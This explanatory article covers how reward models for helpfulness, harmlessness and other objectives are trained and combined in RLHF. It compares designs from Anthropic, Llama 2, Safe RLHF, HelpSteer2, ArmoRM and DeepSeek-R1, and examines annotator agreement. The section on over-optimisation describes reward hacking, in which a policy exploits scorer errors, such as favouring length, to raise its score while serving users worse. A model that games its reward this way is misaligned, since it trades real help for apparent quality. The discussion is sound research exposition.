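# Reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and other objectives: how they are built, how far they agree with people, and how their errors change the trade-offs a language model learns

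## What a reward model is and how several are combined

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher the more people would like the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score stands in for human judgement because training requires far more judgements than a team of people could give.

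Developers first train a chatbot's language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on example responses, and finally use RLHF to train it on preferences. Researchers call the model in this last stage the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, which here is a whole response.

A single score is often not enough, because people want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, and these goals conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Developers who want control over that trade-off often train a separate reward model for each quality, or *objective*, and then combine the scores.

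### From choices to scores

A reward model is built from a *preference dataset*, which contains prompts, each with two responses and a label for the one an annotator chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from the PRISM dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer. The label doesn't record the reason, which could have been correctness, caution or length.

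Raters find it easier to compare two responses than to score one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, notes that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two is better. The choice of pairs also matters, because the reward model may learn only coarse distinctions if every rejected response is plainly bad, and the labels become noisy if the two responses are nearly alike.

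The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rate sports teams from their results. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap of 0 into 50%, a gap of 1 into 73% and a gap of 3 into 95%.

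Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Response A explains the chemistry in full, including quantities, and response B briefly lists the combinations to avoid. If a helpfulness model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since σ(1.5) is about 0.82, the model predicts about an 82% chance that a person judging helpfulness would prefer A.

Training runs this calculation backwards, from labels to scores. For each labelled pair the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

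loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss on this pair is −log 0.82, or about 0.20, if the annotator chose A, and −log 0.18, or about 1.70, if the annotator chose B. An optimiser adjusts the network to minimise the average loss over the dataset, which widens the score gaps that match the labels and shrinks or reverses those that do not. The network is often itself a language model, with its final word-predicting layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting this last layer alone is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the network's internal representations of the two responses.

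### What the labels leave undetermined

Adding 10 to the scores of both A and B leaves the gap at 1.5, the probability at 82% and the loss unchanged. The same holds for any constant, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine where zero lies. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and a response scoring 2.0 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response scoring −1.0 on another.

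This is mostly harmless for training a policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by such a constant lead to the same best policy under the standard training objective, which the next part describes. To compare several reward models on one scale, however, researchers have to pick a zero by convention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), for instance, shifts each model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero.

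The labels do constrain the scale of the scores, because doubling every score turns the gap of 1.5 into 3.0 and the 82% into 95%. Roughly, the more predictable the annotators' choices are, the wider the gaps between scores. This matters when scores for different objectives are added together.

Researchers can test a reward model on comparisons it did not see in training, using two measures. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of those comparisons in which the model scores the chosen response higher; random guessing gets 50%. *Calibration* is how closely the model's implied probabilities match people's choices. For example, across all the pairs where a well-calibrated model gives the higher-scoring response about an 80% chance of being chosen, people choose that response about 80% of the time.

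A reward model can rank responses accurately and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. Multiplying all its scores by ten keeps every pair in the same order, so accuracy does not change, but a predicted 82% chance that one response is preferred becomes near-certainty. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while training a policy also uses the size of the gap.

### Training a policy on the score

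The obvious plan would be to adjust the policy until its average score is as high as it will go. Developers rarely do quite that, because a reward model has learned from a limited range of responses and nobody has checked its scores far outside that range. They subtract a charge for straying, the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

maximise: average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

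The divergence is the log probability of a response under the policy minus its log probability under the starting model, averaged over responses that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the starting model would hardly ever write. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give another reason for the penalty, which is that it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

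This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy's probability for a response y is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r(y)/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. In the cleaning-products example, with β = 1, a helpfulness gap of 1.5 multiplies the odds of A against B by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The factor is about 20 with β = 0.5 and about 1.6 with β = 3. No one can list every possible response, so developers approximate the solution with algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses and updates the policy in limited steps. Best-of-n sampling is a cruder alternative that leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

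Either way, the procedure searches for high scores, and some high scores are mistakes. In Zhao's example, annotators often prefer detailed answers because the short ones omit something important, and a reward model may learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality. A policy trained on that model can then produce needlessly long answers that score well but serve the user worse.

*Over-optimisation* is training past the point where a rising score still means better responses. Gao and colleagues tie it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) define it strictly as a regime in which raising the reward model's score lowers the true reward. The *true reward* is the quality people care about, and no one observes it directly. To study how it diverges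 from the reward model's score, experimenters therefore often substitute a *gold reward*, the score from a large reward model used in place of human annotators. They train smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then track both scores as the policy trains.

### Putting several scores into one

With one reward model per objective, a developer still needs a single number to train on. *Scalarization* produces it, most often as a weighted sum. For two objectives, with a weight w between 0 and 1 on harmlessness:

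combined score = (1 − w) × helpfulness + w × harmlessness

Suppose the harmlessness model gives the detailed response A a score of −1.0 and the cautious response B a score of 1.0. The combined scores are then 2 − 3w for A and 0.5 + 0.5w for B. Some developers instead train a *cost model*, which gives more harmful responses higher scores, and subtract its score when combining.

| Weight on harmlessness | Combined score of A | Combined score of B | Higher |
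|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.63 | A |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | B |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.88 | B |
| 1 | −1.00 | 1.00 | B |

The lines cross at w = 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. Above that weight, B has the higher combined score and is chosen. A policy trained with a KL penalty shifts toward B more gradually. With β = 1, the odds of B against A rise by a factor of about 1.3 at w = 0.5 and about 7.4 at w = 1.

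The crossing point depends on both gaps, the 1.5 in A's favour and the 2.0 in B's. Adding a constant to all the harmlessness scores for this prompt does not change it, but doubling those scores lowers it to 0.27. The "43% harmlessness" figure therefore holds only for these two scorers on these scales, and does not measure anyone's values. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, describe an earlier method that rescales each score before weighting, because otherwise whichever score varies most would determine the outcome.

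A weighted sum also lets a high score on one objective make up for a low score on another, which may not be desirable. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two objectives. A response counts as good on an objective if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. One candidate beats the reference 90% of the time on both objectives, while the other wins 99% of the time on one and only 45% on the other. Their Bradley–Terry scores add up to almost the same total when the objectives are weighted equally. But if the judgements are independent, the chance of being good on both objectives is 81% for the first candidate and about 45% for the second. Wang and colleagues propose subtracting the reference response's score from each score, applying log σ to the result, and adding those values instead.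 The sum then tracks the probability that the response is good on every objective, and raising an already high score adds little to it. The independence assumption is debatable, and the plain weighted sum is still the usual baseline.

### The Pareto front

No single weight is right for every application, since a children's tutor and a toxicology database might reasonably need different ones. Researchers therefore often look for a range of policies and plot each as a point whose coordinates are its average scores on the objectives over a set of test prompts. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*. Any move along the front that improves one objective worsens at least one other.

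If scalarization uses only weights above zero, a policy with the highest possible weighted sum lies on the front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. With a KL penalty, the comparison is with policies that stray no further from the starting model. If a weight is exactly zero, the policy may not lie on the front, because the ignored objective might be improvable without making the others worse. Lee and colleagues note, drawing on older optimisation literature, that evenly spaced weights do not give evenly spaced points. The points can bunch up and leave long stretches of the front empty.

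Researchers often compare two fronts by their *hypervolume*, the size of the region each front dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. Take three policies with average scores of (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), and a reference point at (0, 0). Each policy dominates the rectangle between itself and the origin, and together the rectangles cover an area of 6. A fourth policy at (1, 1) would add nothing, since it lies inside that area. Hypervolumes from different papers are seldom comparable, because they depend on the reference point and conventions vary. Lee and colleagues place their reference point just below the worst scores in the comparison, so larger is better. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) measure the area on the other side of the front, so smaller is better.

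There are three main ways to obtain a front:

- Train one policy per weight setting, which is the most direct route and the most expensive, since eleven settings take eleven training runs.
- Train one policy per objective and merge them by averaging their parameters in the desired proportions, which is the method that Rame and colleagues call rewarded soups.
- Train a single policy that reads the weights from its prompt, in a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", as Lee and colleagues do.

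In all three, reward models normally supply both the training signal and the scores that are plotted. Researchers therefore draw the *measured front*. The *true front* would use the true rewards, and no one can plot it. As Rame and colleagues point out, the measured front is only the best that a particular training procedure reached, and better data or a better algorithm might push it outwards.

How far the measured front can guide a choice between policies depends on whether the labels reflect people's considered judgement of helpfulness, harmlessness or another objective, whether reward models trained on those labels reproduce that judgement on prompts and responses they have not seen, and how the models' errors change the front.

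## How separate reward models have been built

The "harmlessness" axis of a Pareto front shows whatever one particular reward model learned from its training data. Developers have asked annotators different questions, used different losses to turn the answers into scores, and combined the scores by different rules. These choices determine, for instance, whether a high harmlessness score means that a reply is safe or only that it is less harmful than the alternative.

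### Anthropic's two datasets

Much of the research on this trade-off uses data that the AI company Anthropic collected in 2021 and 2022. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies, picked one and continued the conversation from it. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

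The workers used one of two interfaces. In the helpfulness interface, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming interface, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply.

Anthropic had red-teamers choose the worse reply so that they could push a successful trick as far as it would go, which suited its other research on harmful behaviour. Training a reward model on these choices requires reversing the labels, so that the reply the worker passed over counts as the better one, even though it may also be bad. Because the conversation continues from the worse reply, later comparisons start from a dialogue that has already gone wrong. Bai and colleagues concluded that the data explores bad behaviour thoroughly but is probably not ideal for teaching good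 behaviour. They advise anyone repeating the exercise to have workers choose the better reply.

Anthropic let workers use their own intuition about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and they often preferred replies with broken web links. When the researchers first reviewed their contributors, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers decided whom to keep by how sophisticated and varied each person's dialogues were, and did not screen for agreement on the labels. Workers could also indicate how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

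The data arrived in three batches:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained with RLHF, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

The base set is balanced between helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons, but the full dataset is not. About 95% of the red-teaming comparisons are between replies from the initial model, while most of the helpfulness comparisons are between replies from improved models. A harmlessness model trained on this data therefore sees few examples of the replies that a better policy produces.

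Bai and colleagues at Anthropic kept the helpfulness and red-teaming datasets separate but mostly trained one reward model on the mixture. A model trained mainly on one kind of data scored much worse than chance on the other, which makes sense if the helpfulness labels favour compliance and the red-teaming labels favour refusal. Larger models handled the mixture better. The team also trained models on each dataset alone, and their accuracy rose somewhat more consistently with model and dataset size.

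### Llama 2: two models and a switch

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, its 2023 family of chat models, and used both in RLHF. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Llama 2* that splitting the task makes each part easier, because a single reward model would have to learn both which reply is better and which prompts are adversarial.

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between replies from two variants of the chat model. They also rated the chosen reply as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Unlike Anthropic, Meta gave annotators criteria for helpfulness, which meant how well a reply fulfilled the request, and for safety, which meant whether it followed Meta's safety guidelines. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could therefore count as helpful but unsafe.

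In the safety task, annotators also recorded which replies were safe. Meta left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, on the grounds that people would prefer safer replies anyway. That may be reasonable for a safety model, but it removes the cases in which an annotator's preference contradicted the safety label. In 18% of the remaining pairs, the preferred reply was safe and the other was not. Both replies were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%, so more than four-fifths of the safety comparisons are between replies with the same safety label.

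Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons of its own and added 1.5 million from public datasets, including Anthropic's. It collected its own comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, it gathered comparisons of replies from the latest chat model, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on replies unlike those it was trained on.

Touvron and colleagues started both reward models as copies of the chat model so that they would contain the same information. Without it, a reward model might give a high score to a confidently stated fabrication that it could not detect.

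The two models were trained on overlapping data. Meta trained the helpfulness model on all its own helpfulness data, plus an equal amount drawn from its safety data and the public datasets. The safety model's data was 90% safety comparisons, from Meta and Anthropic, and 10% helpfulness comparisons. Meta found that this 10% was especially useful when both replies were safe, since comparing their safety then gives the model little information. Because the two models also had a common starting point, they may well share some mistakes.

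Meta used the annotators' grades by adding a margin m to the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin is large for pairs rated "significantly better" and small for near ties. In the cleaning-products example from the previous section, the detailed response A scored 1.5 points higher on helpfulness than the brief response B, so the loss without a margin is about 0.20. An illustrative margin of 1 raises the loss to −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47, and the gap would have to widen to 2.5 to bring it back to 0.20. The margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, mainly on pairs with a clear difference. But it also stretches the scores, so σ of a score gap no longer directly gives the share of people who would prefer one reply.

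To combine the models, Meta used a switch instead of a weighted sum. It first tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe replies. With both scores passed through σ so that they lie between 0 and 1, the rule is:

- use the safety score if the prompt is tagged, or if the safety score is below 0.15;
- otherwise use the helpfulness score.

On the cleaning-products question, the helpfulness scores of 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B become 0.88 and 0.62, and the harmlessness scores of −1.0 and 1.0 become 0.27 and 0.73. If the prompt isn't tagged, A wins, because both replies clear the threshold and the helpfulness scores are used. If the prompt is tagged, the harmlessness scores are used instead, and B wins however helpful A is.

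The threshold is meant to catch unsafe replies to prompts that the tagging missed. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies scoring below 0.15 were unsafe (the precision), but only 55% of the unsafe replies scored that low (the recall). If those rates carry over to untagged prompts, nearly half of the unsafe replies there are rewarded for being helpful. A fixed threshold also assumes that a score of 0.15 means much the same on every prompt, which training on comparisons alone does not guarantee.

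Meta then converted the selected scores back to an unbounded scale and standardised them, which made training more stable and kept the scores in proportion to the KL penalty. The rule has no adjustable weight, so changing the balance would require retagging prompts or moving the threshold. Each setting yields a single policy rather than a Pareto front.

### Safe RLHF: a cost model with a meaningful zero

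The Anthropic and Meta annotators judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, largely on different prompts. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University collected both judgements on the same pairs of responses for *Safe RLHF* (2023). Crowdworkers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the two responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

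The two rankings can conflict. In an example from Dai and colleagues, someone asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal consequences, and the other gives a complete, well-organised answer. The refusal ranks higher for harmlessness and the full answer ranks higher for helpfulness. A helpfulness model trained on such labels should score the full answer higher, so the design relies on the harmlessness model to penalise it. "Helpfulness" here is therefore narrower than in Anthropic's data, where a worker could mark a reply down as unhelpful for any reason, including that it seemed irresponsible.

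The team collected its data in three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gives both harmful and harmless answers. Annotators compared every pair among the three to six different responses to each prompt, which gave 3 to 15 comparisons per prompt. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses.

The helpfulness model uses the standard pairwise loss. The other is a cost model, whose score C rises with harm, and it has two additional terms. With s = +1 for a response labelled harmful and s = −1 for one labelled safe, the loss for a pair is:

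loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ × C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ × C(less harmful))

where s₁ and s₂ are the labels of the two responses. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss again. The others penalise the model for giving a harmful response a negative cost or a safe response a positive one. Dai and colleagues interpret them as comparisons with an imaginary response that sits exactly on the line between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. A harmful response should "beat" it on harm, and a safe one should lose to it. Nobody needs to write that response, because the safety labels already give the result of each comparison.

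Suppose annotators label the detailed cleaning-products response A harmful and B safe, and the model assigns them costs of 1.0 and −1.0:

| Costs of A and B | Ranking term | Term for A | Term for B | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and −1.0 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 3.0 and 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 1.31 | 1.49 |

Adding 2 to both costs leaves the ranking term unchanged, but B, which is safe, now has a positive cost, and the total loss nearly doubles. The safety labels therefore set, though imperfectly, the zero point that comparisons alone leave undetermined. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds put about 86% of held-out responses from those rounds on the correct side of zero and ranked 70% of the held-out pairs correctly.

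With a meaningful zero, the team could set a limit instead of a weight. Training maximises the average helpfulness score on condition that the average cost, plus an adjustable safety allowance d, stays at or below zero. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this into a combined score with a moving weight:

combined score = helpfulness − λ × cost

The algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it once the average falls below. Dai and colleagues also tested a weighted sum with a fixed weight, using seven values from 0.01 to 100. A fixed weight keeps rewarding lower cost no matter how safe the policy has become.

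The limit applies only to the average cost, so many very safe responses can offset a few dangerous ones. Dai and colleagues first wanted a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt, but gave this up because reinforcement learning cannot readily guarantee it. With an average limit, the size of each cost matters as well as its sign, so a cost model that gives polite refusals extremely low scores would let the policy do more harm in other responses.

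### One network with several outputs

Training and running a single network with an output for each objective takes less compute than using separate networks. Such a network is usually trained on ratings instead of comparisons. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of such ratings from the chip company Nvidia. It contains about 10,000 pairs of responses, and annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model is a language model whose last layer produces five numbers, and training minimises the squared difference between those numbers and the human ratings. A weighted sum, in which verbosity counts against a response, combines the five numbers into a single score.

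*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs. The team fitted these outputs to ratings from several existing datasets, using linear regression on top of a frozen language model with 8 billion parameters. Some of the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people. A small additional network sets the weight of each output based on the prompt, so safety can count heavily for a question about poisons and very little for one about spreadsheets. Unlike Meta's tags, which make an all-or-nothing choice, this network can adjust the weights by degrees. The team trained it on ordinary preference pairs.

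An advantage of ratings is that a 3 on correctness is meant to represent the same level of correctness on every prompt, so both the zero point and the scale are fixed. But ratings are harder for annotators, who have to decide between a 2 and a 3 with nothing to compare the response against.

When several objectives share a network, anything it learns about recognising, say, a factual error is available to all the outputs, which helps an objective with little data of its own. But an error in the shared network can make several scores wrong together, and their agreement can then be mistaken for confirmation. Separate networks trained on different data are more likely to make different mistakes, although the two Llama 2 reward models show that separate networks need not have very different data.

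### DeepSeek-R1: two models with different kinds of label

The Chinese company DeepSeek also used separate helpfulness and safety models for its reasoning model R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues describe them in the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025. The team trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. They had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled, averaged the results, and kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also kept the chosen and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the model would not learn to favour long answers.

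DeepSeek's safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines, and it learned to predict the label of each response separately. It used no pairs, whereas the Safe RLHF cost model learned from both labels and comparisons between responses. The rule for combining the helpfulness and safety models resembles Meta's tags, since each general prompt belongs to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and only the corresponding model scores the response. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, while the safety model also scores the reasoning before it.

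In this design, the scores reflect human preference rather indirectly. The helpfulness score predicts the judgments of a language model that learned from people, and the safety score predicts how a rulebook would be applied.

### The scorers that trade-off research borrows

Most academic work on Pareto fronts uses small, ready-made scorers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face instead of these developers' models. Researchers have used the same few for years. Lee and colleagues (October 2026) use five of them as the training signal for a policy based on Llama-2-7B.

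Two of the five are versions of GPT-2 large, a 2019 language model with about 0.8 billion parameters. One was trained on the helpful half of Anthropic's data and the other on the harmless half. Lee and colleagues credit both to *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method that writes the desired scores into the prompt. Ray2333 reports test-set accuracies of 72.6% on the page for the helpfulness model (*gpt2 large helpful reward model*) and 73.7% on the page for the harmlessness model (*gpt2 large harmless reward model*). On both pages, Ray2333 says that the accuracy nearly matches that of larger models and tells users to format conversations as in Anthropic's dataset.

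So the scorer gets more than one in four comparisons wrong on data like its training data, although some of those labels are surely debatable. It is also roughly a ninth the size of the 7-billion-parameter policy it trains and, unlike Meta's reward models, does not share the policy's knowledge. It will therefore often have no basis for marking down a false but plausible statement.

Lee and colleagues use a smaller GPT-2, trained on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, to score summary quality. Three of the five scorers are therefore trained on human preferences.

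The humour objective is Dhiab's *humor-no-humor* (2023), a classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell jokes from other text. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.95 out of 1. This is much higher than 73%, but for an easier task. The score is weak evidence of whether the classifier can tell which of two chatbot replies is funnier, or whether a user wants a funny reply at all. Judging by the training log, the classifier was trained on about 27,000 examples, but the fields for the data description and intended uses are blank on the model's page. Lee and colleagues observe that in practice the objective rewards short, casual replies over long explanations, so their instruction to the policy describes humour as being brief and casual, asking quick questions and adding playful asides.

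The faithfulness objective is *bart-faithful-summary-detector*, from CogComp, a language research group at the University of Pennsylvania. It classifies summaries as "hallucinated" or "faithful", and its page gives no accuracy figure. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built it to help correct generated summaries, as described in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*. Their system looked for names and quantities in a summary that did not appear in the source, produced variants with other names or quantities in their place, and used the classifier to choose the best one. To get unfaithful examples for training, they took correct reference summaries and replaced the names with others of the same type. The loss includes a term that ranks the correct summary above the altered one, so the classifier learned from pairs, but the team's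 substitutions determined which summary in each pair counted as better.

In CogComp's example of an error the classifier should catch, the source reports that Ban Ki-moon was re-elected in 2011, but the bad summary has him elected in 2007. A summary can also be unfaithful with every name and date correct, if it reverses who did what to whom or turns a suspicion into a fact. This training procedure doesn't teach the classifier to notice such errors. Missing them matters more in reinforcement learning than in the original task, because a policy can rewrite the whole summary, whereas the variants differed by no more than a few words.

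In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model, a type of preference model, with the raw output of a safety classifier and found that harmlessness improved much less, as judged by GPT-4. A plausible reason is that a classifier only has to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, without ranking the responses in each group, while training a policy requires a signal for which of two unsafe responses is better. This was a single comparison on one small model, and it tested safety, not humour or faithfulness.

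Classifier outputs also make the weights harder to interpret. For both humour and faithfulness, Lee and colleagues add the classifier's raw output for the desired class to the other scores in a weighted sum. A helpfulness gap of 1 means that the higher-scoring response is predicted to be preferred 73% of the time, but a gap of 1 in the "humorous" output corresponds to no particular preference rate. That output alone doesn't determine the classifier's estimated probability that a text is a joke either, because the estimate depends on the difference between its two outputs. A weighting of "50% humour, 50% helpfulness" therefore adds scores from two scales, though nobody has established how a point on one compares with a point on the other.

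Papers also give the same reward models different names. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, plot a front between "faithful" and "hallucination" for the Reddit summaries. Their "faithful" scorer is the GPT-2 model of summary quality, and their "hallucination" scorer is the BART detector. Lee and colleagues call these two models "summary" and "faithful", respectively. The two "faithful" axes are therefore not comparable, since the first reflects people's overall taste in summaries and the second detects swapped names. Lee and colleagues also found that the two scorers rate responses almost independently, so a front between them can show little trade-off.

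### The designs side by side

| Design | Data | Question behind the label | Loss | How the scores combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Bai and colleagues) | 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons | Which reply is more helpful and honest? Which is more harmful? | Pairwise | Mostly one model trained on both |
| Llama 2 (Touvron and colleagues) | 1.4 million comparisons, plus public data | Which reply is better under the guidelines, and by how much? | Pairwise with a margin | Switch, by prompt tag and safety threshold |
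| Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues) | Two rankings of the same pairs, plus safety labels | Which is more helpful? Which is more harmful? Is each one safe? | Pairwise; the cost model adds classification terms | Helpfulness, with a limit on average cost |
| HelpSteer2 | About 10,000 rated pairs | How does this response rate from 0 to 4 on each attribute? | Squared error | Weighted sum |
| ArmoRM | Ratings from several datasets | Varies across 19 objectives | Squared error; pairwise for the weights | Weights that depend on the prompt |
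| DeepSeek-R1 | 66,000 pairs; 106,000 prompts with safety labels | Which response does DeepSeek-V3 prefer? Is this response safe? | Pairwise; classification | One model per prompt, by dataset |
| GPT-2-large scorers (Ray2333) | The two halves of Anthropic's data | As for Anthropic | Not stated | Usually a weighted sum |
| Humour classifier | Text labelled joke or not | Is this a joke? | Classification | Usually a weighted sum |
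| Faithfulness detector (Chen and colleagues) | Correct summaries and altered copies | None; the alteration supplies the label | Classification plus ranking | Usually a weighted sum |

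## How far people agree on the labels

A reward model can represent people's judgement only as well as its labels do. A simple way to check the labels is to have two people judge the same pairs of responses and count how often they pick the same one, which would be half the time if they chose at random.

After collecting their data, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that the company's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons from the test set, which mixes helpfulness and red-teaming. They called this poor compared with agreement in two OpenAI projects, one on summarisation and one on InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained to follow instructions. Hiring may explain part of the gap, because OpenAI chose its InstructGPT labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, 2025), while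 Anthropic chose its crowdworkers by the quality of their dialogues. The 320 comparisons may also have been unusually hard, since the reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

Two datasets from Peking University give separate rates for each objective. Safe RLHF took its annotation scheme from the other one, *BeaverTails* (2023).

| Data | Who was compared | Question | Agreement |
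|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Bai and colleagues) | Researchers with crowdworkers | Which is more helpful, or more harmful? | about 63% |
| *BeaverTails* | Crowdworkers with each other | Is this response safe? | 81.7% |
| | | Which is more helpful? | 62.4% |
| | | Which is more harmless? | 60.9% |
| Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues) | Crowdworkers with each other | Helpfulness | 69.0% |
| | | Safety | 66.5% |
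| | | Which is better overall? | 61.7% |

In BeaverTails, people agreed much more about whether a response was safe than about which of two responses was more harmless. Chance doesn't explain the difference, because about 45% of the responses were labelled safe, and random labelling in those proportions would produce only 51% agreement. A likelier reason is that many pairs contain two safe or two unsafe responses, and ranking those requires a finer judgement. For a cost model like the one in Safe RLHF, the labels that set the zero point are therefore more dependable than those used to train its ranking.

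*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement on newer data as weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 0.39 for Nvidia's HelpSteer2, in which three to five people rated each response for overall helpfulness, and 0.27 for MultiPref, in which four people compared each pair. Neither figure converts into a percentage like those in the table. The HelpSteer2 figure covers all the annotations, but the version that Nvidia first released leaves out the samples with high disagreement, so anyone who measures accuracy on that version is testing on the easier pairs.

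### What 63% agreement implies

Suppose every comparison has one right answer, and each annotator finds it with probability p, independently of the other. With two options, the annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.63 and solving gives p = (1 + √(2 × 0.63 − 1)) / 2, or about 0.755. A reward model that always chose the right answer would match a label only when the annotator had also chosen it, so it would match about 75.5% of the labels. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 81% for helpfulness and 79% for safety in Safe RLHF, and about 75% and 73% for the two comparisons in BeaverTails.

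On this reasoning, the GPT-2 scorers that trade-off researchers borrow, with reported accuracies of 72.6% and 73.7% on Anthropic's data, are already close to the best possible. But 63% agreement is compatible with very different situations:

| What lies behind the 63% | Best possible accuracy on the crowdworkers' labels |
|---|---|
| Everyone errs independently and equally often on every pair | 75.5% |
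| Everyone agrees on 26% of pairs and opinion splits evenly on the rest | 63% |
| Researchers are always right and crowdworkers err independently | 63% |
| Researchers are always right and crowdworkers all make the same mistakes | 100% |

In the last case, a reward model could match the crowdworkers' labels perfectly and still be wrong on 37% of pairs.

Anthropic's own comparison suggests that crowdworkers may have shared some labeling habits. Its largest reward model matched the researchers' choices only slightly more often than the crowdworkers' labels did. If the crowdworkers' errors had been independent, training on tens of thousands of their labels should have averaged out many of those errors, and a perfect model would have matched the researchers about 75.5% of the time. Either the model was still far from perfect, or it had learned to favor qualities that crowdworkers liked and researchers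 didn't.

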